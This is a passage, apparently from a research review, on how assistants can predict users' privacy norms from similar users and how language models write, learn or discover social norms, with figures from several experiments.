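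Serramia and colleagues recruited another 50 people to evaluate the norms and kept the results of the 47 who passed an attention check. Each participant answered 32 questions and then rated the appropriateness of six norms, three of them predicted and three with random outcomes. Participants rated the predicted norms significantly higher, with an average 24% of the way from the random norms' average to a perfect score. The researchers point out that even a person's true preferences would probably not get a perfect score, because people rate inconsistently and think of circumstances that the question left out. The comparison is weak, though, because any sensible default should beat random norms. A comparison with the majority's norms would have shown whether users notice the benefit of personal predictions.

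The experiments also support using a confidence measure, since higher confidence went with smaller errors in all three tests (correlations between −0.63 and −0.74). The best results came from giving almost all the weight to whether the neighbours agreed with each other, and little or none to how close they were to the user. One possible reason is that separation is capped at 1. When two people share five or more questions, a few small disagreements are enough to reach the cap, which gives them the same separation as complete opposites.

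But the result for *u*₃ would be worse if the program ignored closeness and put all the weight on agreement among neighbours. It would then assign full confidence to a prediction based on one user who shares none of *u*₃'s known opinions.

### Using contexts and neighbours together

Zhan and colleagues also predict decisions from similar users, but describe each request by its context. A new user first answers two questions, such as with whom they would share banking details and with whom they would share music. The program then finds the five most similar users, called neighbours. When a request arrives, it looks for a norm about exactly the same context, first among the user's own norms and then among the neighbours'. If it finds none, it uses the norm whose context is most similar. If that context is too different, it follows a majority vote of the neighbours.

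The program calculates the similarity between two contexts as a weighted sum, in which the recipient counts for 50%, the type of data for 30% and everything else for 20%. Zhan and colleagues took these weights from the analysis in the original survey. Two types of data are similar if people consider them about equally sensitive, and two recipients are similar if they have a similar relationship to the user.

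The researchers treated a random tenth of the survey participants as new users, used the rest as the pool, and repeated this ten times. They converted the survey answers into yes-or-no decisions.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| similar users and contexts, with the user reviewing every 16th decision | 84.9% |
| similar users and contexts, no review | 83.5% |
| logistic regression that keeps learning | 77.2% |
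| the 2022 model by Zhan and others | 74.1% |
| neural network | 68.0% |
| random decisions | 50.1% |

Without reviews, accuracy rose from 78.3% with one neighbour to 83.5% with five, then fell to 81.1% with 20. The researchers chose five neighbours because that number worked well on this dataset, so the method might do slightly worse on new data.

One of their comparisons comes close to measuring the value of domain knowledge. The opening questions concerned the most and the least sensitive types of data. When the program picked two types at random instead, accuracy without reviews fell from 83.5% to 73.2%. A third version needed no information about sensitivity, because it picked the contexts on which earlier users' answers varied most. Its accuracy was 73.6% with five such contexts and 82.0% with 30. Knowing which data people find sensitive therefore seems to reduce the number of questions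 needed. The reduction is probably smaller than it appears, since the survey had 15 kinds of recipient and a user has to consider all of them to fully answer "With whom would you share banking details?"

The program can also make the wrong decision when two contexts are scored as similar. Suppose a user has refused to share their contacts with a weather app for advertising, and the app now requests them for storm warnings. The recipient and the type of data are the same, so the similarity is at least 0.8, above the threshold of 0.6 for reusing a norm. If neither the user nor any neighbour has a norm about storm warnings, the program refuses. The weights reflect which parameters mattered most across the whole survey, but for this user the purpose matters more than the recipient.

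The results do not show which method is better. Zhan and colleagues could not compare their method with that of Serramia and colleagues, because the latter predicts how acceptable a flow is rather than a yes or no. They also criticise it for requiring a lot of input, and the experiment did use about 71 known answers per person. But their claim that it cannot directly decide whether to share data is too strong, because the thresholds turn many of its predictions into permissions or prohibitions.

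### Permission requests from AI agents

Newer assistants use language models to choose tools and data on their own while they work on a task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that such agents need too much data for users to approve each item. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary future assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas of life and 21 tools, including a weather service, and each participant answered 20 questions about permissions. For each item of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it.

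In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not require. Many participants did not notice. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive data and often refused to share social security numbers even for tasks that required them. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment scenarios but only 22% in finance.

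Wu and colleagues then tested three ways to predict these decisions:

- A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received a description of the participant and a list of the participant's earlier decisions. The description included age group, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
- A collaborative filtering program learned from all participants. It represented each user and each request as a list of numbers, adjusted so that a high product of the two lists indicates that the user would probably agree.
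- A combination gave the language model the collaborative filtering program's most confident predictions as additional examples.

The researchers used only "always share" and "never share" as correct answers. This gave them 7,563 decisions by 181 people, 5,244 of them in favour of sharing.

| | Collaborative filtering | Language model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct decisions | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
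| shared although the user refused | 16.7% of refusals | 17.9% | 15.2% |
| withheld although the user agreed | 16.7% of approvals | 14.6% | 14.8% |

The combination was the most accurate, but it was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the language model, which had no access to other users' decisions. This difference is about as large as the reported variation in the results (0.7 points for the language model and 0.4 for the combination). In this experiment, a user's own history was nearly as informative as that history combined with other users' preferences. Other users' preferences might matter more in a larger pool, or when the assistant knows little about its own user.

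Most of the participants' firm decisions were in favour of sharing, so the 85% should be compared with the 69% that an assistant would have scored by always sharing. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the combination scored 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. It was still more useful than always sharing, because it respected about 69% of refusals instead of none. With the participant's decisions on one to four tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

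The combination got 15% of decisions wrong. In about 350 of these cases it would have shared data against the user's wishes, and in about 780 it would have withheld data the user was willing to share. A user can usually correct an unwanted refusal by answering a question, but cannot take back data that a tool has already received. Unwanted refusals were especially common in finance, where the program withheld 28% of the data that users would have shared. In social scenarios it more often made the opposite mistake, and shared 23% of the data that users wanted to keep private.

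The test also left out the less certain decisions. On average, participants chose one of the two permanent options only about 45% of the time, and otherwise asked the assistant to check with them again. An assistant in actual use would face those requests too. Wu and colleagues also write that their later analyses consider only data that the tasks required. If those analyses include the prediction tests, the reported accuracy does not cover requests for data a tool doesn't need, such as the weather app's.

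### Where domain knowledge is still necessary

According to the position paper, collaborative filtering works on any device without knowledge of what the preferences mean. This is true of the formula, but a complete system also needs a list of items, people to rate them, and enough similar users, each of which can require domain knowledge.

In both experiments, people used knowledge of the domain to prepare the list of items. Serramia and colleagues took their 825 items from a survey that used contextual integrity to choose which recipients, types of data and conditions to ask about. The experiment therefore shows that a program can ignore the contexts once experts have used them to write the questions. Wu and colleagues generated their scenarios with a language model, but three researchers then removed duplicates and grouped similar types of data, such as "address" and "location". That grouping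 is a judgement about the domain, since a user may give a shop their address without wanting it to know their current location.

New items cause a bigger problem because nobody has rated them. When a manufacturer adds a tool, there are no neighbours to select and no ratings to average. Wu and colleagues state that collaborative filtering alone cannot make predictions about unseen data. In the voice assistant survey, each question had about 360 answers because researchers had paid people to answer. A popular new tool might collect that many ratings within hours, but a tool with 40 users never will. The first users of any new tool have to decide without help.

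Methods that use meaning can deal with a new item immediately. The program by Zhan and colleagues looks for a similar context, and a language model can compare a new tool with earlier ones by reading its description. A developer could also treat the new tool as an existing item, for example by applying the ratings for "share contacts with a weather app" to every weather app. These solutions bring back domain knowledge, as a similarity measure, as what the language model learned in training, or as a developer's decision. Collaborative filtering cannot connect a new item to similar ones by itself, because it treats two apps with almost the same name like any other two items.

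Users with unusual opinions have few neighbours whose answers would help predict theirs. The test by Serramia and colleagues on the 100 people with the most varied answers is encouraging, but a person with varied answers can still belong to a large group whose answers vary in the same way. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy differed greatly between individuals. Their program made no mistakes for 13% of participants but averaged about 70% accuracy for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant gladly shared data about travel, health and the home but mostly refused in social, financial and shopping scenarios. The program predicted 49% of this person's decisions correctly, about as many as a coin toss would.

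The confident recommendations from collaborative filtering were also less reliable for participants who were hard to predict (90% correct, compared with 99.5% for those who were easy to predict). The language model tended to follow a recommendation even when it was wrong.

The ratings must also reflect what people want. The position paper describes preference information as readily available from large systems of users, but it also argues that many people never change their default settings and agree to requests automatically. A program that learns from such data will learn the defaults and the hurried answers. For example, if a thousand users have given a weather app their contacts just to get a forecast, an assistant that copies them will hand over the next user's contacts without asking. The experiments largely avoid this problem because they use questionnaires, which people answer when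 they aren't trying to get an app to work. A manufacturer would need a similar source of considered answers, which would bring back much of the cost of a survey.

### Other people in the household and the address book

Collaborative filtering assumes that each profile belongs to one person. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the method would work for a family that shares a smart speaker. If one parent always refuses to share location data and the other always agrees, the speaker may combine their answers into a profile that fits neither of them, and then look for users with similar profiles. *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, a follow-up paper by Serramia, Criado and Luck, addresses agents with several users and notes that a group may have no well-defined collective preference, especially in a public place where people come and go.

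People who never use the device have no profile. If a user and all five neighbours are willing to share their address books, the program predicts permission, and the friends listed in those books have no influence on the result. Under contextual integrity, this agreement would not be sufficient. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), which proposes designs for assistants that share information, describes the theory's norms as widely accepted rules of a society. An assistant could combine the two approaches by using predictions only for choices that society leaves to the individual, but it could not identify those choices from a list of personal preferences.

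### The privacy of pooled preferences

Predicting from other users also requires collecting their preferences, which can be sensitive. A profile might show that somebody lets friends see their location but hides it from their partner, or shares everything except medical appointments. A company that pools millions of profiles knows what each person wants to hide and from whom. The prediction paper does not discuss this risk.

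Even without access to the pool, somebody could learn about another user from the predictions. A controlling partner who knows several of a user's ratings could open an account with the same ratings and see what norm the system predicts for sharing location with a partner. If the system uses only the nearest neighbour, and that neighbour is the user, the prediction is the user's own answer. Averaging over five or more people hides each answer better, but for *u*₁ in the example above, the extra neighbour changed a correct prohibition to no norm.

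Fake accounts could also change the predictions. An advertiser could create many profiles that copy common patterns of answers but approve of sharing contacts with its weather app. The fake accounts would then become neighbours of real users who gave similar answers, and those users' assistants might permit the sharing without the advertiser having to persuade or deceive any user.

Federated learning can avoid some of this risk because devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Wu and colleagues cite work by Brandão and others that uses it to predict privacy preferences for mobile apps. This approach would reduce what the company knows about each person, but it would not keep out fake accounts, and it would make them harder to detect because nobody could see the profiles.

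### Confidence thresholds, questions and new predictions

Serramia and colleagues do not expect every prediction to be good enough for a norm. In the position paper, they propose to create norms only when confidence is high, to ask the user directly in sensitive contexts, and to predict existing norms again as more data comes in.

Accepting only the most confident predictions improves accuracy but leaves users to decide many more requests themselves. When Wu and colleagues did this with the combination, 94.4% of the accepted predictions were correct, but they covered only 26% of requests. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% correct on 27% of requests. It seems most useful for questions on which similar people clearly agree.

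The position paper suggests basing confidence partly on how many known preferences the user and the neighbours have in common. The formula in the later paper leaves this number out, so agreement on five ratings counts as much as agreement on 50. A developer could add it without any knowledge of the domain, and it would help with users like *u*₃, whose only neighbour shares a single rating with them.

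Asking users in sensitive contexts requires identifying those contexts. Serramia and colleagues suggest inferring them from the pool of users, since a context that appears in many users' prohibitions is probably sensitive. This works for contacts and bank details, but less well for data that is harmless to most people and dangerous to a few, such as the location of somebody hiding from a violent relative.

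They also argue that users will pay more attention if the assistant asks less often and adapts the question to its prediction. For the weather app, the assistant might tell the user that people with similar preferences usually refuse, then ask whether the user wants to refuse too. This seems plausible, but neither prediction experiment tested it. A study testing it would have to compare people's answers in the middle of a task with the answers they give later, when they have time to think. It should also check whether a suggestion helps people express their own view or just leads them to accept the suggestion.

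Predicting norms again can correct a norm when more users join or opinions shift, and it lets an assistant replace an early guess once more people have rated a new tool. It works less well when one person's life changes. For example, the user from the previous section moves to a place with frequent floods and now wants the weather app to warn relatives. The user's old ratings still match those of the same people, most of whom live where it rarely floods, so a new prediction will confirm the ban on sharing contacts until the user says otherwise.

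## Tests of language models that write or learn norms

Collaborative filtering needs ratings of a new tool, but a language model can use the tool's description instead. Its training text also contains much about how people expect each other to behave. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, propose using that knowledge in place of norms that people encode by hand. They write that developers usually give an agent its domain knowledge as logical formulas, and that the agent has all its norms before it starts. They consider this unrealistic for open systems where norms change, and add that the nuances of real norms are hard to capture in a formal model.

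Their design would use a language model for three tasks:

- discovery, which means finding out what norms a society has;
- reasoning, which means working out which norm applies to a situation and whether somebody has violated it;
- conformance, which means choosing an action that complies.

In one example, a child under three asks a childcare robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie consults a model trained on childcare scenarios, which flags that fetching the scissors would violate two norms. The model then suggests asking the child's mother whether the child may use safety scissors. Rosie stores the new, more specific norms in memory so that it can apply them next time without consulting the model. No developer had to write a rule about scissors, whereas a panel writing SLEEC rules would have had to anticipate them.

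Savarimuthu and colleagues caution that generic norms from a general-purpose model will probably not work for agents that serve a particular domain or culture. They propose training the model further on examples that people have labelled. But they warn that experts who label such examples may be expensive, that culture-specific data is even harder to obtain, and that models perform much worse in languages with little training text. Much of the work of acquiring norms therefore remains, even though the proposal removes the need to translate them into logic.

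Further training also fixes the norms at one point in time. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep up with changes by learning new norms from sanctions, such as being told off, and storing them in memory. They present all this as a vision and report no experiments, but other researchers have since tested several parts of it.

### Norms that most people already know

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* tests models on five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. For each norm, GPT-4o wrote six stories of about 100 words each and drew each one as a four-panel comic strip. The main character follows the norm in some stories and violates it in others, and bystanders may praise, advise, scold or do nothing. The models answered eight questions about each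 story, such as what the norm was and whether anybody scolded the violator. Each model gave 240 answers about the texts and 240 about the comics.

| Model | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, comics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| average of all five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Intern-VL3. All five had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for not objecting to a violation.

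These scores are high, but the test is fairly easy. Six of the eight questions need only a yes or no, and in many stories a bystander's reaction shows that somebody has broken a norm. A robot rarely gets such help and usually has to notice by itself that a norm matters for what it is about to do.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder skill. In one example, a person asks for a mug in a shared kitchen that has one clean mug and two dirty ones. The person means the clean mug if they want a drink, but a dirty one if they are washing up. The test covers seven such norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to remove a hazard before tidying away dirty items.

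The researchers wrote 120 scenes and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 scenes in which the intended object received the most votes or tied for the most, then generated 9,000 variants by changing the objects and settings. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose the intended object about 44% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 did best with 57%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 43%.

In another version of the test, the models also received each scene as a list of logical facts, such as which object is a mug and which is dirty. On average, this made almost no difference. The facts described the kitchen exactly but left out the norm that people drink from clean mugs, so this more formal description gave the models no more information about what to do.

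Abrams and colleagues suggest that models lack such norms because people seldom write them down. Kayser and Nouioua gave the same explanation for why crash reports leave out the norms of driving. However, some of the models' mistakes may be reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous request. In the test, only 31% to 65% of people's answers, depending on the norm, named the intended object and nothing else, and for several norms people agreed no more than they would by chance.

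### Writing rules that somebody can enforce

A language model that knows a norm may still write a rule that nobody can apply. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attendance rule for a restaurant. The model may write a fluent policy that relies on a tracking system the restaurant doesn't have, or on staff testimony that nobody records.

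To avoid this, their program decides what a rule will refer to before it writes any prose. It divides the rule into five slots. For the weather app, the slots could contain the following:

| Slot | Content for the weather app |
|---|---|
| Scope | weather apps on this assistant |
| Trigger | an app tries to read the address book |
| Norm | the app must not read it until the user grants access in the settings |
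| Evidence | the log of data access and the log of changes to the settings |
| Procedure | the assistant compares the times in the two logs and cuts off an app that read the contacts too early |

The program needs three inputs: a goal, a schema that lists the available roles, places, objects and actions, and a list of the records the system keeps. It then collects candidates for the slots. Of the about 50 candidates per goal in the main experiment, 17 came from a language model and the rest from rule templates (14), the records (ten) and the schema (nine).

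Trying every combination of candidates would take too long, so the program starts with one and keeps proposing changes. It may replace the content of a slot, adjust a number, choose different evidence, or change the trigger and the evidence together. A scoring function *s* rewards structures that fit the goal and rely on existing records, and penalises those that nobody could carry out. The program accepts a change from structure *a* to structure *a′* with probability

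min(1, exp((*s*(*a′*) − *s*(*a*)) / 0.08))

The program accepts every improvement. It also accepts a change that lowers the score by 0.08 in 37% of cases, and one that lowers it by 0.24 in 5% of cases. Occasionally accepting a worse structure helps it escape a combination that no single change can improve. After 200 steps, it writes the selected structure as a sentence and polishes the wording, but rejects any edit that drops a required record.

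Kong and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. Suppose that the scoring function is never off by more than ε_C, that the search ends within ε_S of the best score, and that writing the rule out as prose costs at most ε_R. The finished rule is then worse than the best available one by at most

ε_S + 2ε_C + ε_R

The error of the scoring function counts twice because the program may overrate the structure it chooses and underrate the best one. With errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the loss is at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15. "The best available one" means only the best combination of the collected candidates. If no candidate for the norm slot mentions storm warnings, the guarantee still holds, but every candidate fails the user who wants those warnings.

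### How good the generated rules were

The main benchmark has 116 goals set in simulated places such as restaurants, farms and public squares. The researchers used 16 goals to tune the program, 88 for the main test, and 12 from a held-out type of scene. GPT-5.1 graded each rule on whether it was specific, executable, fluent, readable and faithful to the goal. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, a simple prompt averaged 68.8% and the search averaged 81.0%.

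The improvement did not carry over to stronger models. With GPT-5.1 as the writer, a simple prompt scored 84.1% and the search 81.5%. Simple prompts also scored higher than the search with Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B. The search scored highest with all these models only when Kong and colleagues combined the grade with a feasibility check, which counts for 20% of the total. The check examines the choices in the five slots rather than the finished sentence, which probably favours a program built around the slots.

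The language model's contribution to feasibility is also doubtful.

| With GPT-4o-mini, 88 goals | Average grade | Passed the feasibility check |
|---|---|---|
| simple prompt | 68.8% | 0% |
| search without the model's candidates | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| search with the model's candidates | 81.0% | 51.1% |

Adding the model's suggestions made the rules more readable but less likely to be feasible. On average, nearly seven of the roughly 19 items in a structure with these suggestions still had no support in the records. Three human annotators who examined 48 tasks found a smaller difference in feasibility. They judged 75.0% of the rules strictly executable with the suggestions and 81.3% without them, but preferred the rules with the suggestions overall. A developer who needs enforceable rules might use a language model to improve the wording and take the content from elsewhere.

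Kong and colleagues also tested 53 tasks based on 15 public policy documents, such as the GitLab handbook and the rules of the Debian software project. The search passed the feasibility check every time, compared with 62% for a simple prompt. Each task came as a card that summarised the norm and listed the required and forbidden actions, the available evidence and the requirements for the procedure, so the program did not have to work out what the policy should require. Care experts did this kind of work for the SLEEC rules.

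The schema and the records are domain knowledge too, and errors in them matter. Irrelevant entries in the schema lowered the average grade by 2.1 points, missing information by 5.4 and incorrect information by 9.7. Kong and colleagues argue that an organisation can derive most of this input from databases, access settings and logs it already has, and needs to do so only once for many rules. This argument is convincing for a restaurant with an electronic check-in system, and probably for the maker of a voice assistant.

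The assistant's logs still don't record why an app reads the contacts. A program that gives priority to rules with good evidence would therefore tend to forbid reading the contacts without a grant, even if the user objects only to advertising. That rule would be easy to enforce, but it would also block storm warnings.

When the researchers replaced the candidates for one slot at a time with candidates from unrelated goals, the grade fell most for the slot that contains the norm itself and much less for the evidence slot. Knowing what the rule should require therefore mattered more than knowing how to check it, at least for the grade.

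### Norms that groups of agents create

Researchers can let many agents develop norms among themselves instead of asking one model to write a rule. CRSEC, a 2024 system by Ren and others, does this in a simulated world. Its name stands for creation, representation, spreading, evaluation and compliance, the stages a norm goes through. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, the norms reduced conflict between the agents in experiments. The same paper mentions a 2025 experiment by Ashery and others in which large groups of language-model agents developed shared naming conventions without a central authority, and a minority could shift the group's convention.

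CRSEC is one of the bottom-up approaches described earlier, except that its agents can express norms in words, so people can inspect the norms. Only the agents judge these norms, however, so the norms may not be right for anybody outside the simulation.

Kong and colleagues adapted CRSEC's prompts for creating and representing norms to their own benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, the resulting rules scored 63.2%, lower than the rules from a simple prompt. This is weak evidence about CRSEC as a whole, because Kong and colleagues left out the stages in which agents spread and evaluate a norm.

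### Learning a norm from refusals

An agent that joins an established group may find nobody willing to explain the group's existing norms. Researchers use the term "normative competence" for the ability to work out from interaction which norms a community enforces.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with agents that debate difficult multiple-choice questions. Two agents running GPT-5 Nano know a norm and always follow it. The third agent, running Gemma 3 4B, is a newcomer. If the newcomer's message complies with the norm, the other two share their reasoning, which helps it find the right answer. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer can also observe some debates without taking part.

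The 48 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. One requires a check mark somewhere in every message, and another requires the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". These norms are very different from rules about privacy, but they test whether a model can learn without prior knowledge. A user's personal preferences can be just as hard to predict from training, which wouldn't reveal, for example, that a particular user trusts one weather app and not another.

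A newcomer that could look back at the last ten debates still failed to learn the norms, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They built four versions:

- the first rewrites the message to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule;
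- the second writes down a rule and then applies it;
- the third does the same but also compares accepted messages with refused ones;
- the fourth keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe about the norm.

The component can run on a different model from the newcomer, and the choice of model made a large difference. Averaged over the norms and the versions, the messages' compliance rate was 68.5% with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Compliance also varied by type of norm, averaging 60.8% for norms that only required inserting something, such as a symbol, and 17.2% for norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times. Some of these failures were probably in carrying out a norm rather than in discovering it.

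The version that never states a rule worked best, averaging 61.4%. The version that writes a rule first reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. This is a drawback for anyone constructing norms, because an agent that imitates its neighbours well may comply without leaving a written rule to inspect.

### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents habits that no norm required, such as using a particular symbol. The group never refused anybody for lacking these habits, so a competent newcomer should ignore them. But models that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the rule the component wrote also required a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

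Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms. Wynn and colleagues cite studies in which preschoolers did this less when copying had a downside. To test whether the models would too, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that use up space, such as opening with a sonnet or listing twelve numbered steps. The models kept copying, and with Gemma 4 31B, accuracy on the questions and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

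A home assistant could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose every household it observes shares its shopping list with a grocery app, one also shares its contacts, and nobody complains about either. An assistant that copies what it sees might treat both practices as expected, and only a clear reaction from the people concerned could correct it.

### Learning from penalties

Refusals in the debates are hard to interpret because a message has many features and the newcomer doesn't find out which one was wrong. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much clearer feedback. Its newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café, with five to nine other agents, and might have to order at the counter and then leave. Whenever any agent violates the hidden norm, a red X marks that agent for one step, so the newcomer can see who violated it and when.

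The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it writes down its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. Li and colleagues then hold its last guess fixed and test the newcomer on new tasks, first in the place where it learned and then in a different one. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer completes its task without a violation. The table gives the success rates in the place where it learned.

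| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| access (12 norms) | stay out of a marked zone | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| procedure (11) | move only on certain turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| coordination (16) | queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| allocation (11) | take seats in a set order | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| all 50 norms | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

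Four smaller models, with roughly 8 to 11 billion parameters, succeeded in at most 3.3% of attempts. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals if violations are ignored, so the tasks were not the main obstacle for the large models. With violations counted, its success rate fell only slightly in an unfamiliar place, to 51.3%, so what it did learn mostly transferred.

Fifty participants tried 25 of the norms, and Li and colleagues report only the best performance for each norm, which gives 88%. This is fair evidence that people can solve the tasks, but weak evidence that the average person would do better than Opus 5.

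The most important result for norm construction is that the models learned most from violating the norm themselves, less from seeing another agent penalised, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may come within six cells of an agent from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief, all without penalty. The model gave up the belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own.

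The test's design may contribute to this pattern. The model's input includes a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else, so compliant behaviour drops out of the input after ten steps. This cannot fully explain the example, because ten steps would have contained about 30 contradicting moves on average.

An assistant that learns mainly from its own violations has the same weakness as IRON, because it would have to share a user's contacts before it could learn that the user objects. It would also need a penalty as clear as the red X, which appears immediately and is never wrong. The hurried user in the weather example gives no such penalty.

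### Whether a larger model or more training would help

The two studies' results on copying partly conflict. For the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an additional habit that carried no penalty. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This suggests that some models can distinguish norms from habits when the feedback is clear.

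But the conditions differed. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debates, the researchers selected norms it already handled perfectly, and a red X gives more information than a refusal to answer. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. The studies are also not fully independent, since Baek and Hadfield co-authored both.

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 norms and testing it on the other 17. The most successful training combined two exercises, choosing a permitted action and judging whether another agent's action was a violation. It raised the success rate from 0% to 13.7%, so some of what the model learned transferred to new norms. The main weakness remained, however, because the model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might respond differently.

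### Stating a norm and leaving a model to find it

GPT-4o correctly answered 98.8% of questions about familiar norms, in stories about queues and litter, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in only 55.3% of attempts in NormGym, where a model has to learn a community's hidden norms. The gap comes from the difference in tasks, not from testing a weaker model in NormGym, since Claude Opus 5 is the newer of the two. Many people have written that you should not push into a queue, so a model can recall that norm, but no text in its training mentions the particular café where customers queue in a zigzag, so it has to discover that one.

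Two of the tests also measured what happens when the researchers simply state the norm.

| Test | Model | Norm not stated | Norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing the right household object (Abrams and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| choosing the right household object (Abrams and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| completing a task without a violation (Li and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 90.7% |

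In the first two rows, the models received the scene as logical facts in both conditions. Stating the norms may have helped partly because it showed the models which of several reasonable answers the researchers wanted. The third row has no such ambiguity, because an action in NormGym either violates the norm or does not. These models could apply most norms they were given in plain English, so their main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

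This supports half of the proposal by Savarimuthu and colleagues. If a user says "only share my contacts for storm warnings", an assistant may no longer need a developer to translate the sentence into logic. Without such a sentence, a model has to rely on what most people think. Its output might well reflect that people dislike apps that advertise to their friends, but a norm based on that dislike has the same limits as the majority norms from the survey by Abdi and colleagues.

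GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to comply in about 9% of attempts even after the researchers had told it the norm. For an address book, it would be safer to have ordinary software block access until the conditions hold, and to use the language model only to interpret what the user said.

If somebody notices that a norm has changed, a user can update a plain English version by editing one sentence. A norm that a model has learned by itself may be harder to correct. In NormGym, the stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept violating norms and receiving penalties. The norms stayed the same throughout each run, so the test did not measure how models react to a change. But a model that keeps a wrong belief despite repeated penalties would probably also be slow to notice that a correct belief had gone out of date.
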